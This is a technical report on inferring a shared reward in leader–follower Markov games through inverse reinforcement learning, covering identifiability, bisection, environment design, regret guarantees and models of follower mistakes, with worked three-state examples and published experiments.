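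Part of the state may also be beyond both agents' control. Suppose the three-state game has weather, which changes at random whatever the agents do, and the shared reward may depend on it. A bonus for rain adds the same expected amount to every policy, so the follower behaves the same with or without it. No number of episodes can reveal the bonus, even though the leader's influence is still 2. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a negative result for environments with such variables.

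Research on noisy experts also considers direction. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* requires that actions have sufficiently varied effects on the transitions. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares two environments by the angles between their sets of undetectable reward changes. The smallest angle is always zero, since an added constant is undetectable in every environment. The larger the second angle, the better a reward inferred from both environments transfers to a new one. All the angles are small when the environments have similar transitions, so in this setting small changes do limit what the learner can infer reliably. Villin and colleagues use these angles to construct test environments that are more or less alike.

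Kleine Büning and colleagues conclude that the leader can solve the problem if it has sufficient power over the transitions, but they do not define how much is sufficient. They expect bounds on the reward lost while the leader learns to depend on some measure of this power, and leave finding them as an open question. Influence alone cannot be that measure, because it has the same value for a leader who can identify r* and one who cannot.

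They also note that the leader generally does not need to recover Aff(r*) to cooperate optimally, because other rewards may lead it to the same behaviour. For example, the leader who can send the route only to states 1 and 2 never learns which of them is better, but the pair does best by jumping everywhere, and the follower does so whatever the leader believes. Similarly, when choosing environments, Kleine Buening and colleagues consider it wasteful to use demonstrations to learn the rewards of states that no optimal policy visits in any available environment.

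## Can several ordinary responses replace the ideal one?

A leader that does not know the shared reward cannot tell which policy is ideal, but it can approach that policy in steps, choosing each new policy based on the follower's earlier responses. Each response then only has to rule out some of the rewards that the earlier ones left, rather than narrow them to Aff(r*) on its own.

### Bisecting the reward of one state

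Suppose the leader in the three-state game already knows that state 3 is the best state and state 1 the worst. The only thing left to learn is how far the reward of state 2 lies along the way from r₁ to r₃, which is the fraction

t = (r₂ − r₁)/(r₃ − r₁).

Under r*, t = 1/3. The leader picks a number c between 0 and 1. In state 1, it plays its three actions with probabilities c/3, 2/3 and (1 − c)/3. In states 2 and 3, it plays each action with probability 1/3. The route and the jump are then identical in those two states, so the follower's choices there provide no information.

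In state 1, the expected next reward on the route exceeds that of the jump by

(r₂ − (1 − c)r₁ − cr₃)/3,

which is positive exactly when t > c. (Taking the route also raises the value of state 1 slightly, but that does not change the sign of the comparison.) The follower therefore takes the route if t is above c and jumps if t is below c. The leader can start with c = 1/2 and always try the midpoint of the remaining interval next. The jump has an expected next reward of 1.33 throughout.

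| c | Probability that the route from state 1 leads to states 1, 2, 3 | Expected next reward on the route | Follower in state 1 | Remaining interval for t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 1.17 | Jumps | 0 to 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 1/12, 2/3, 1/4 | 1.42 | Takes the route | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| 3/8 | 1/8, 2/3, 5/24 | 1.29 | Jumps | 1/4 to 3/8 |
| 5/16 | 5/48, 2/3, 11/48 | 1.35 | Takes the route | 5/16 to 3/8 |

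After n episodes the interval has width 1/2ⁿ, so ten episodes narrow it to less than 0.001. As c approaches 1/3, the route's probabilities approach 1/9, 2/3 and 2/9, the ideal policy's probabilities in state 1.

Ties do less harm here than in the test of a guessed reward, but mistakes do more. If t were exactly 3/8, the follower would be indifferent in the third episode, but either choice would leave 3/8 at one end of the interval, and later episodes would narrow the interval towards 3/8. The follower has to detect smaller and smaller differences, since the two actions differ in expected next reward by 0.08 in the second episode and by only 0.02 in the fourth. If it jumped by mistake in the second episode, the leader would conclude that t is at most 1/4 and would search below 1/4 from then on.

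Bisection also reduces the pair's reward. Starting from state 1, the pair earns between 12 and 12.3 in each of these episodes, compared with 27 when the leader sends the route to state 3.

With N states, the leader can run one bisection for each of the N − 2 states between the worst and the best in the same episodes. From an intermediate state i, the route leads back to i with probability 2/N, to the worst state with probability cᵢ/N, to the best state with probability (1 − cᵢ)/N, and to each other state with probability 1/N. In the worst and best states, the route is the same as the jump. The follower's choice in state i then depends only on the rewards of i, the worst state and the best state, so the bisections do not interfere. Ten episodes narrow every interval to less than 0.001, whether the game has three states or 392.

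### Finding the best and the worst state

Amin and Singh's learner can present an agent with any environment, and it finds the best state with a knockout tournament. It pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. The state the agent chooses is at least as good as the other, whatever the discount factor. One environment compares all the pairs at once and eliminates half of the candidates, so about log₂N environments are enough. A similar tournament finds the worst state.

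They then make the best and worst states inescapable. In each other state, the agent can stay for good or accept a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. Bisecting α for all these states at once gives their rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. With 392 states, each tournament takes 9 environments, so two tournaments and ten rounds of bisection take 28 environments.

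These environments require more control over the transitions than the routes described above, which shift probabilities by at most 1/N, but they give the agent a much stronger incentive to choose correctly. With 392 states and the same error in c, the agent loses hundreds of times as much reward by choosing wrongly between staying and gambling as the follower would by choosing wrongly between the route and the jump.

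### Choosing from a limited set of environments

Few leaders can create every environment. In an example from Amin and Singh, the learner can only build walls in a grid. An agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, but another square y on that path may be rewarding too. The agent's behaviour under a different arrangement of walls shows that it values y. In a third arrangement, the agent goes to y, which is at most 4 steps away, rather than x, which is at least 11 steps away. This limits how much more x can be worth than y.

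For a fixed collection of environments, they propose a greedy rule. After each observation, the learner computes the set of feasible rewards of bounded size and measures its volume. It then chooses the environment with the largest guaranteed reduction in that volume, whichever feasible reward is true and whichever optimal policy the agent plays.

Their guarantee compares this greedy rule with the best possible method. Suppose some method can always remove a volume W using n environments. An environment removes no more volume late in the process than it would at the start. So if n environments together can close the gap between the volume already removed and W, at least one of them can close 1/n of it. Each round of the greedy rule therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/n of the gap, and the total volume removed comes within ε of W after n ln(W/ε) rounds. For example, if the best method needs five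 environments, the greedy rule removes 99% of the same volume in about 23.

The volume of the feasible set is an imperfect measure of progress towards Aff(r*). A follower who mixes two actions reveals an exact equation between rewards, which reduces the volume to zero, but with four or more states the set can still contain many rewards outside Aff(r*). Amin and Singh let the learner replace volume with any other measure or with a prior distribution over rewards.

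They tested the rule on 10 × 10 mazes in which one random square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The learner saw the agent's complete policy after each round. To keep the computation manageable, it chose each maze from ten random candidates and estimated volumes from 1,000 sampled rewards. Two other learners picked their mazes at random.

After 25 rounds, the largest error in any square's reward was 0.27 for the greedy learner and 0.97 for the better of the random learners. A learner who found the main reward but missed all the smaller ones would have an error of 1, so 0.97 is a poor result. The greedy learner reached that error after 16 rounds. Learning from one maze left an error above 5, even with the best of 100 mazes and the best penalty on large rewards. These figures are averages over 20 simulations in which the agent never made a mistake.

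When the leader has a short list of candidate rewards, it can choose policies that distinguish between them. In *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games*, Ward, Yu and colleagues (2023) study a leader and a follower who steer vehicles and have different objectives. The follower tracks the leader's trajectory, with some noise, and the leader has to find out which of several known objectives the follower has. For any planned trajectory, the leader can predict how a follower with each objective would move. It looks for the trajectory that makes the two most similar predictions as different as possible, allowing for the noise.

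In one of their simulated games, the leader controls three vehicles and has to work out which one the follower is pursuing. The optimised plan sends the vehicles in different directions. In the other game, a driving assistant suggests a trajectory and has to tell whether the driver tends to go slower, faster or exactly as suggested.

Over 100 simulations, Ward and colleagues found that the leader's beliefs usually approached the truth faster with optimised trajectories than with random ones. The gain was several orders of magnitude in the pursuit game, but in the driving game it became clear only after six seconds. The method assumes that the follower does not try to deceive the leader, which is easier to defend when the two share a reward.

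A leader with a list of candidates can use the same principle in a Markov game. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning leaves the reward unidentifiable because it takes place in one environment, and they suggest combining it with several tasks. In Kleine Büning and colleagues' game, each leader policy similarly gives the follower a new environment.

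### Acting on a guess

Kleine Büning and colleagues propose a simpler procedure, which they call Algorithm 1. The leader never chooses a policy for the information it will yield. In each episode it acts on one reward that fits everything so far:

1. The leader commits to a policy and observes the follower's complete response.
2. It adds the resulting inequalities to those from earlier episodes.
3. It picks one non-constant feasible reward with the randomised linear programme described earlier.
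4. It computes a joint policy that is optimal under this reward and commits to the leader's half of it in the next episode.

In the last step, the leader can plan as if it controlled both agents. The follower best-responds to the leader's half of the joint plan, so the two earn at least as much reward as they would if the follower carried out the half planned for it.

If the leader in the three-state game starts by sending the route to state 1, the follower jumps, which implies r₂ + r₃ ≥ 2r₁. The linear programme then returns one of four rewards: (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1/3, 2/3, 0) or (1/3, 0, 2/3). State 2 is best in two of them, and state 3 is best in the other two.

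If the leader draws a reward that favours state 2, it sends the route there, and the follower jumps again. This gives r₁ + r₃ ≥ 2r₂. The non-constant rewards the programme can now return are (0, 0, 1), (1/3, 0, 2/3) and (0, 1/3, 2/3). State 3 is best in all of them, so the leader sends the route to state 3 from then on.

If the leader instead draws a reward that favours state 3, the follower takes the route and the pair does as well as possible. But (0, 2/3, 1/3) is still feasible, and the leader eventually draws it. The leader then abandons the best policy for one episode and makes the route lead to state 2. It sees the follower jump, which rules this reward out.

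In both cases the leader spends one episode on state 2, and the pair loses 15 if it starts in state 1. The final feasible set still contains (1/3, 0, 2/3), which ranks state 1 above state 2, because the leader never plays a policy that would exclude it. Algorithm 1 soon earns the maximum but leaves the ratio between the rewards undetermined. Bisection would find this ratio but earn little in the process.

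### When the algorithm stops losing reward

An episode's *regret* is the expected reward that the pair loses because the leader did not play the best policy. Kleine Büning and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that the average regret of Algorithm 1 converges to zero with probability 1 under two conditions. First, the follower must best-respond and choose at random among equally good responses. Second, whenever a non-constant reward r leads the leader to a joint policy that is suboptimal under the true reward r*, some best response under r* to the leader's policy must be suboptimal under r. Together, these conditions give a leader who loses reward by acting on a wrong r some chance of seeing a response that contradicts it.

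The proof groups rewards that have the same best responses to a given leader policy. There are finitely many groups, because there are finitely many deterministic policies. Suppose the leader plays a suboptimal policy because of a wrong reward r. By the condition, the follower may respond in a way that would be a mistake under r, which rules out every reward in r's group. Since each group can be ruled out only once, the leader plays suboptimally for this reason only finitely many times.

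The published proof instead relies on the claim that each elimination shrinks the feasible set by at least a fixed volume. That does not follow, because earlier episodes may already have excluded most of the group. Counting the groups repairs the argument as long as the leader plays deterministic policies. The proposition gives no rate of convergence, and the number of groups can be very large.

Kleine Büning and colleagues describe their assumptions as mild, but the second condition covers every non-constant reward, including those with several equally good states. This condition fails even in the three-state game. Under (0, 1/2, 1/2), states 2 and 3 are equally good, so a leader may choose routes from state 1 to state 2 and from the other two states to state 3. Under r*, the pair would do better to go straight from state 1 to state 3. But the follower's only best response is to take every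 route, which is also optimal under (0, 1/2, 1/2). The failure did not matter in the example above, because the linear programme never returned that reward.

### A wrong guess that no response refutes

In other games the failure is permanent. One such game has a hall, a left room and a right room. At each step, the follower pushes either the left or the right door, and the leader unlocks one of them. If the follower pushes the locked door, the pair stays in the hall. Once the pair enters a room, it stays there. The true rewards are 0 for the hall, 1 for the left room and 2 for the right room, and γ = 0.9.

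Suppose the leader wrongly believes the left room is the better room and always unlocks the left door. The follower pushes it, because the left room is better than the hall. A follower who preferred the left room would do the same, so this response gives the leader no evidence against its belief, however often it repeats the policy. Starting in the hall, the pair earns 9 instead of 18.

Algorithm 1 draws a new reward in every episode, so it also tries the right-hand door. The follower goes through that door too, and the leader learns only that both rooms are at least as good as the hall. From then on, the linear programme returns a reward that puts all its value on either the left room or the right room, each with probability 1/2. The leader opens the wrong door in half of all episodes, and the average regret stays near 4.5 forever.

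If the leader unlocked each door with probability 1/2, the follower would push the right one until it opened, and that single episode would show that the right room is at least as good as the left. The reward in that episode would be about 16.4 instead of 18, but the leader could safely open the right door every time afterwards. Algorithm 1 never unlocks the doors this way, because splitting the probability between them has no benefit under any single reward.

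In Kleine Buening and colleagues' method for environment design, the learner picks the environment in which it expects even its best policy to lose the most reward. An environment with only one open door scores zero, because the same action is best whichever room is better. If the learner considers the two rooms equally likely to be the better one, the environment in which each door is open half the time scores highest.

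The rule also avoids unsolvable environments, since there is nothing to lose where nothing is achievable. When the highest score is zero, optimising the average of the rewards that the learner still considers possible gives optimal behaviour in every available environment. If the learner can choose the transitions in each state separately, as a leader does by choosing its policy, it can find a good environment efficiently by adapting standard planning methods.

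This method considers only what the learner knows at the end and ignores the reward the pair loses during the demonstrations. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) accounts for both. It selects leader actions using Fisher information, which measures how strongly the follower's behaviour depends on the unknown quantities, and a variant weighs this information against the leader's own costs. The follower is noisy and has its own cost function, and the paper proves that the method is consistent, meaning that its estimates converge to the truth as observations accumulate.

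### Do changing environments help in practice?

Kleine Büning and colleagues tested their approach in Maze-Maker, where a push succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise moves the cart to a random neighbouring cell. They also tested it in randomly generated games with 200 states and four actions per agent, limiting each agent's influence on the transitions. In both, the leader's initial policy was random.

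In one set of experiments, the follower best-responded and the leader saw the follower's complete policy. Kleine Büning and colleagues compared Algorithm 1 with Ng and Russell's heuristic, which used only the follower's response to the initial leader policy. Averaged over five runs, Algorithm 1 had considerably lower regret within a few episodes in both environments.

The other set of experiments used a follower who played *softmax* responses, choosing each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a constant, here 10. The leader did not know this constant and saw only one trajectory per episode. Algorithm 1 does not apply here because a follower who makes mistakes can violate the inequalities. The leader instead used a Bayesian method that samples pairs of a reward and a constant in proportion to how well they explain the trajectories. It then planned with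 the averages of these samples, allowing for the follower's mistakes.

For comparison, Kleine Büning and colleagues ran a Bayesian learner on repeated trajectories from the initial leader policy. Both learners improved with more data, but the one that changed its policy improved more on average over ten runs.

These results support the claim that responses to several leader policies are more useful than responses to one. They are weaker evidence for the leader's method of choosing policies, since no experiment included a leader who changed policy at random. Kleine Büning and colleagues also plot regret without tabulating it, which makes the size of the gains hard to judge. Low regret does not imply that the inferred reward is close to Aff(r*), as the three-state game shows.

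In a maze experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues compared three learners that each saw six trajectories. One chose three mazes, saw two trajectories in each, and located all three goals. Of the other two, one always saw the same maze and one saw random mazes, and neither found all the goals. Some of the random mazes were unsolvable and gave the learner no information. The researchers present the comparison as an illustration on example mazes.

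A larger experiment used a continuous maze and three simulated robots. Each learner saw 50 expert trajectories. One learner chose the environments in which the expert acted, another drew them at random from the same set of 20, and a third saw every trajectory in a single environment. Kleine Buening and colleagues then trained new policies on the inferred rewards in ten environments that no learner had seen. Scores are scaled so that the expert gets 100 and a random policy gets 0, and the table gives standard errors.

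| Task | Environments chosen by the learner | Environments chosen at random | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 |

The learner that chose its environments did better in all four tasks than the learner with a single environment. Compared with random choice, it scored higher in the continuous maze and in Swimmer, and slightly lower in the other two tasks. The gap in Swimmer is not much larger than the standard errors. Swimmer is also an odd test of reward learning, because a policy that copied the expert's actions scored 130 there.

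In the continuous maze, more data did not make up for a lack of variety in the environments. The learner that chose its environments improved until it had seen about 25 trajectories, while further trajectories from a single environment made no significant difference.

Choosing environments carefully probably matters most when many of them reveal nothing, as in the mazes used by Amin and Singh and by Kleine Buening and colleagues, in which a few rewarding squares lie behind walls. In the robot tasks, by contrast, where the environments differ in gravity and in the robot's body, nearly any change may give the learner new information.

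## Does a follower who makes mistakes reveal more?

A follower who best-responds reveals which action is best in each state, but not by how much. If the follower sometimes takes a worse action, and does so less often the more reward it would lose, the leader can infer the size of the loss from how often the mistake occurs. One response distribution can then give the leader information that would otherwise take many episodes of bisection. However, the leader needs enough observations to estimate the frequencies, and it needs the right model of how they depend on the loss.

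### From inequalities to equations

Economists and cognitive scientists model human choice with the *softmax response* that Kleine Büning and colleagues used in their experiments. The follower plays action b in state s with a probability proportional to

exp(β Q(s, b)),

where Q(s, b) is the value of playing b now and as well as possible afterwards, given the leader's policy. The number β ≥ 0 is the *inverse temperature*. A follower with β = 0 chooses at random, and as β grows its policy approaches a best response.

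Comparing the probabilities of two actions and taking logarithms gives

log π(b | s) − log π(b′ | s) = β (Q(s, b) − Q(s, b′)).

If the follower plays b twice as often as b′, for example, then b is worth log 2/β, or about 0.69/β, more. The reward of the current state is the same for both actions, so it cancels. What remains is the difference in expected next value. With b₁ as the reference action, every other action b satisfies

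log π(b₁ | s) − log π(b | s) = βγ × (entry s of (P_{b₁} − P_b)V),

where V holds the values of the states under the best response. A best response would only tell the leader whether the right-hand side is positive or negative. From a softmax response the leader learns its exact size.

Suppose the leader knows β. It then has a system of linear equations in the N unknown values. Adding a constant to V never changes the right-hand side, so the leader can determine V at most up to a constant. It can do so exactly when the differences P_{b₁} − P_b for all the other actions, stacked into one matrix, have rank N − 1, meaning that N − 1 of the rows are linearly independent. The reward then follows from

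r(s) = V(s) − γ max_b (entry s of P_bV),

and adding c to every value adds (1 − γ)c to every reward. One response therefore identifies the reward up to an added constant.

The leader needs this rank condition. If it fails, some non-constant w satisfies (P_{b₁} − P_b)w = 0 for every b, so V + w fits the response as well as V does. Replacing V with V + w changes the inferred reward by w − γP_{b₁}w. This change is at least (1 − γ) max w where w is largest and at most (1 − γ) min w where w is smallest, so it is not constant either.

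If the leader does not know the follower's inverse temperature β, it cannot learn the scale of the reward. A follower with reward kr and inverse temperature β/k behaves exactly like one with r and β, whatever the leader plays. So the leader can identify the reward only up to a positive affine transformation, as with a best-responding follower.

### The ideal policy without ties

In the three-state game, the leader plays the ideal policy from the earlier sections against a softmax follower with β = 1. The values under the best response are 12, 13 and 15.

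| Current state | Log-ratio of jump to route | Probability of jumping | What the leader infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 2V₁ + V₃ = 3V₂ |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 3V₂ = 2V₁ + V₃ |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 5V₃ − 4V₁ − V₂ = 14 |

The solution is V₂ = V₁ + 1 and V₃ = V₁ + 3. Jumping is optimal in every state, so each state's reward is its value minus the same number, which makes the reward vector (0, 1, 3) plus a constant. If the leader does not know β, the 14 becomes 14/β and the reward vector is (0, 1, 3)/β plus a constant.

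Ties cause no ambiguity here, because a softmax follower plays tied actions equally often and so has only one response. This response also rules out constant rewards, under which the follower would jump half the time in state 3 as well. The mistake in state 3 led a leader who expected no mistakes to infer the reward (96, 71, 0), but here it is evidence for r*.

### Policies that need no guess

Unlike the ideal policy, the rank condition does not depend on the reward, so the leader can choose a policy that meets the condition before learning anything.

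Suppose the route from each state leads back to that state, so taking it means staying put. The three rows of differences are (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/3, −2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 1/3, −2/3), which have rank 2. Under r*, it is best to jump in states 1 and 2 and stay in state 3. The values of the three states are then 23.25, 24.25 and 30, which average 25.83. A softmax follower with β = 1 jumps with probability 0.91 in state 1, 0.81 in state 2 and 0.02 in state 3.

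The leader finds from these numbers that V₂ − V₁ = 1 and V₃ − V₁ = 6.75. The formula for r(s) then gives rewards that differ by 1 and 3, as they do under r*. The same policy would identify any other reward. A best-responding follower would jump in states 1 and 2 and stay in state 3 whether the reward were r* or (1, 0, 3), so its response does not show whether state 1 or state 2 is better.

Not every leader policy works. If the leader sends the route to state 3 from every state, all three rows are the same and the rank is 1. The follower's mistakes then reveal how far the value of state 3 exceeds the average, but not how states 1 and 2 differ in value.

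The rank condition is also easier to meet than the conditions for an ideal policy. In the earlier discussion of influence, a leader who could send the route only to states 1 and 2 had no ideal policy for r*. With a softmax follower, this leader can send the route from state 1 to itself, from state 2 to itself and from state 3 to state 1. Jumping is always best, but with β = 1 the follower jumps with probability 0.77 in state 1 and 0.57 in state 2. The follower is more likely to stay in state 2, so state 2 must be better than state 1, and the probabilities determine exactly how much better.

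### Followers who allow for their own mistakes

The softmax follower plans as though it will play perfectly from the next step on. An entropy-regularised follower instead maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising, which at each step is λ times the entropy of its action probabilities (−Σ π log π). Its policy has the same exponential form, with 1/λ in place of β, but its values include future bonuses and the reward lost through future randomness.

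Under the ideal policy with λ = 1, an entropy-regularised follower jumps with probabilities 0.494, 0.506 and 0.678 in states 1, 2 and 3, instead of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.70. The entropy bonus is smallest in state 3, where the follower's choices are most one-sided. From state 1, the route leads to state 3 less often than the jump does, so the follower takes the route slightly more often than it otherwise would.

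*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* works out what such a policy reveals when the learner knows λ. If the reward may depend on the follower's action, then for any choice of values V exactly one reward explains the policy:

r(s, b) = λ log π(b | s) + V(s) − γ × (entry s of P_bV).

The observed policy thus leaves all N values free. Counting gives the same result, because there are N|B| unknown rewards but only N(|B| − 1) independent action probabilities. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so one of them is determined by the rest.

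For a reward that depends only on the state, the right-hand side must be the same for every action. This gives the log-ratio equations again, and so the same condition for identifying the reward up to a constant. The paper's version of the condition is that the constant vectors are the only ones that all the differences P_{b₁} − P_b send to zero. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* writes it as a rank of N − 1.

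With deterministic transitions, the follower's policy identifies a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if chains of links connect all the states. Two states are linked if the follower can reach either of them in one step from the same state.

Links also explain a limitation of Maze-Maker, even though its transitions are random. A reward there disappears after the cart has reached it, so the current state alone determines which rewards remain at the next step, and states with different sets of remaining rewards are never linked. Suppose every step after the last reward had gone gave an extra 1, and reaching the last reward gave 9 less. With γ = 0.9, the extra rewards are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 when the cart reaches the last reward, so the two changes cancel and no decision changes. This holds for best-responding followers too, so Maze-Maker has no ideal policy. The leader could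 exclude such reward functions only if it knew beforehand that, for example, empty cells give no reward.

### When the reward depends on the follower's action

When the reward depends on the follower's action, a second response from a different environment can supply the N missing values, as in the two-expert result mentioned earlier. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests whether two environments differ enough by using a matrix with 2N columns. For each action b, the matrix has I − γP_b for one environment next to I − γP_b for the other. The two experts identify the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2N − 1.

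In the three-state game, the jump is the same whatever the leader plays, so the condition reduces to requiring that the route's transition matrices under the two leader policies differ by a matrix of rank 2. The leader can achieve this by letting the follower stay put in one episode and sending the route to state 3 from every state in the other.

Environments usually differ enough unless their structure prevents it. In the paper's experiments, 100 randomly generated pairs with 18 states and five actions all had the required rank of 35. But in a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, the rank was 552 instead of 799, because the firm cannot influence its productivity. The reward became identifiable once the learner knew it was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, the capital left after depreciation, and investment.

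A tiny error in an estimated transition matrix can also raise the rank, so the same paper gives a safer test for learners who estimate the transitions. The second-smallest singular value of the matrix, which measures how close the rank is to dropping, must exceed a bound proportional to the estimation error.

### Estimating the reward from trajectories

So far the leader has seen the follower's exact probabilities. When it sees only one trajectory per episode, it has to estimate the reward and the inverse temperature from a limited number of choices. The Bayesian method from the experiments of Kleine Büning and colleagues works as follows:

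1. The leader starts with a uniform prior over non-negative rewards that sum to 1 and an exponential prior over β.
2. For a candidate pair (r, β), it computes the softmax probability of every follower action it has seen, given the leader policy in force at the time, and multiplies these probabilities together.
3. It draws samples from the posterior distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. This algorithm repeatedly proposes a small change to the current pair and accepts or rejects it at random, with a probability that depends on how well the new pair explains the data.
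4. It averages the sampled rewards and the sampled values of β, then plans its next policy with the averages.

The method combines episodes with different leader policies and needs no special treatment of ties or mistakes. It also works with other models of the follower, as long as the leader can compute the probability of each action.

The published formula for the probability of a trajectory has a small error. It makes the product in step 2 proportional to exp(β ΣQ), where the sum runs over the actions taken, but omits the factor that makes the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That factor depends on r and β, so it cannot be dropped when comparing candidates. In state 1 of the ideal policy, for instance, a follower with reward r* jumps with probability 1/2 for every β. But exp(βQ) grows with β, so a leader who used the shortened formula would treat each jump as evidence that the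 follower hardly ever makes mistakes.

Restricting rewards to sum to 1 doesn't fully fix their scale. A follower with reward (0, 1, 3) and β = 1 behaves exactly like one with (0, 1/4, 3/4) and β = 4, or with (1/7, 2/7, 4/7) and β = 7. Since these pairs produce the same behaviour, only the prior separates them, and the exponential prior favours the smaller β. Averaging adds a small error. The average of the last two rewards is still a positive affine transformation of r*, but it matches the follower's behaviour with β ≈ 5.1, while the average of 4 and 7 is 5.5. A leader using both averages would therefore expect slightly fewer mistakes than the follower makes.

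### How many mistakes are useful?

A follower reveals little if it is nearly random, because its probabilities hardly depend on the values, or if it is nearly perfect, because it makes too few mistakes for the leader to estimate how rare they are. If the follower plays an action with probability p, an estimate of the log-ratio log(p/(1 − p)) from n visits to the state has a standard error of about 1/√(np(1 − p)).

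Under the leader policy that lets the follower stay put, jumping in state 2 is worth 1.425 more than staying. The table gives the number of visits to state 2 needed to estimate this difference with a standard error of 10% of its value, assuming that the leader knows β.

| Inverse temperature β | Probability of jumping in state 2 | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | about 20,000 |
| 1 | 0.81 | about 315 |
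| 10 | 0.9999994 | about 760,000 |

For a given difference in value, the standard error is smallest when the follower takes the better action about 92% of the time. In state 3, where jumping is a much worse mistake, a follower with β = 10 would jump with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The leader would never see it happen and could conclude only that staying is much better, which gives an inequality instead of an exact equation.

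Weak control over the transitions also makes estimation harder. If the leader's choice of destination takes effect only one time in ten, the rank of the differences stays the same, but the log-ratio in state 3 under the ideal policy is a tenth as large. The leader then needs about 84 times as many visits to estimate it with the same relative precision.

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study the same difficulty in repeated one-shot games, where there are no states and the follower has its own reward. They assume that the follower is entropy-regularised, that the leader knows its inverse temperature, and that its reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Earlier methods solved the log-ratio equations directly, and their error bounds grow with the inverse of the rarest action's probability. In the worst case, this inverse grows exponentially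 with the inverse temperature. With two actions, it is about a billion when the inverse temperature times the largest allowed size of the weights is 10.

Bergerault and colleagues instead choose the weights that make the observed actions most probable, and they choose leader policies whose responses are informative about those weights. The leader's loss from acting on its estimate then shrinks as 1/√K after K interactions, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method can have a better worst-case rate in K. They also prove that if the leader uses a single fixed policy, then in some games no method can guarantee a loss below a certain positive level with probability above 1/2, however many responses the leader sees. In a one-shot game with |B| follower actions, each policy gives only |B| − 1 equations, so a single policy cannot determine all the weights when d is larger than |B|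 − 1.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives finite-sample guarantees for a least-squares reconstruction of the reward from an entropy-regularised policy in single-agent games with states.

### When the leader has the wrong model of the mistakes

All these results depend on the leader knowing how the follower's mistakes relate to the reward they lose. Suppose the follower plays the softmax response to the ideal policy with β = 1, but the leader believes the follower is entropy-regularised with λ = 1. The leader then infers the reward (0, 1, 3.33) instead of (0, 1, 3). If the follower is entropy-regularised and the leader assumes the softmax response, the leader infers (0, 1, 2.71). Both errors are small and preserve the ranking of the states.

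The two models are equally informative when the leader assumes the correct one. For rewards that may depend on the whole transition, Skalse and Abate cite the result that exactly the same changes to the reward leave the follower's behaviour unchanged under either model. A leader who assumes the wrong model still infers a wrong reward, because it uses a different formula to convert the same probabilities into rewards.

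Other errors can change the ranking. Suppose that the leader lets the follower stay put, and that the follower is less attentive in state 1, with β = 0.5 instead of 1. It then jumps away from state 1 with probability 0.76 instead of 0.91. A leader that assumes β is the same everywhere concludes that the follower minds staying in state 1 less than it does. If the leader fits values to the log-ratios by least squares, it infers a positive affine transformation of (0.29, 0, 2.39), which ranks state 1 above state 2.

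In this case the leader can detect the error. The three rows of differences add up to zero, so under the softmax model the three log-ratios must too. With a uniform β of 1 they are 2.325, 1.425 and −3.75, which add up to zero. With the inattentive follower they add up to −1.16. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* points out that a state-only reward can explain a policy only if the log-ratio equations have a solution, and that this is a real restriction because there are usually more equations than unknowns. The paper suggests least squares as one option when there is no solution. The check misses some errors, including both mix-ups between the softmax and entropy-regularised models under the ideal policy.

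The leader learns more from a follower's mistakes only if they are rarer when they lose more reward. Kleine Büning and colleagues also consider an *ε-greedy* follower, who usually plays a best response but with probability ε picks an action at random. If this follower takes the better action 90% of the time in every state, its log-ratios under the stay-put policy are 2.2, 2.2 and −2.2. They do not add up to zero, and least squares gives states 1 and 2 the same reward. The follower makes mistakes equally often however much worse the other action is, so the leader learns no more than it would from a best response.

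*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* determines which wrong models a learner can tolerate, for rewards that may depend on the whole transition and a learner with unlimited data. The answer depends on what the learner wants from the reward:

- If the inferred reward must rank all policies correctly, a learner who assumes the softmax response can be wrong about the inverse temperature and nothing else. The same holds for a learner who assumes entropy regularisation and is wrong about λ.
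- If the inferred reward only has to have the right optimal policies in the observed environment, the softmax assumption is safe for any follower who plays every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The entropy-regularised follower does not always qualify, because it may often choose a worse action that leads to states with larger bonuses.
- A learner who assumes that the follower is optimal cannot tolerate any error, even for this weaker goal.

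The paper's negative result about wrong discount factors may not hold if the learner knows that the reward has a restricted form, but knowing that it depends only on the state is not enough. In the stay-put episode with a correct softmax model, a leader who assumes γ = 0.5 instead of 0.9 infers rewards of (0, 1.8, 8.4). This puts state 2 21% of the way from the worst state to the best, instead of 33%.

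How far these models apply to people is uncertain. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that human data differ observably from data generated with the standard models. A leader can estimate β from a person's choices, but even with a correct estimate it may infer the wrong reward if the person's mistakes follow a different rule.

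## What if the reward depends on the agents' actions?

In most of the report so far, the shared reward has depended only on the state. But many shared penalties come from actions. In the maze, unlocking a door or pushing the cart may take effort. The reward is then a function r(s, a, b) of the state, the leader's action and the follower's action.

A follower who knows the leader's policy μ averages over the leader's actions, as it already does with the transitions. It faces the reward

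r_μ(s, b) = Σ_a μ(a | s) r(s, a, b)

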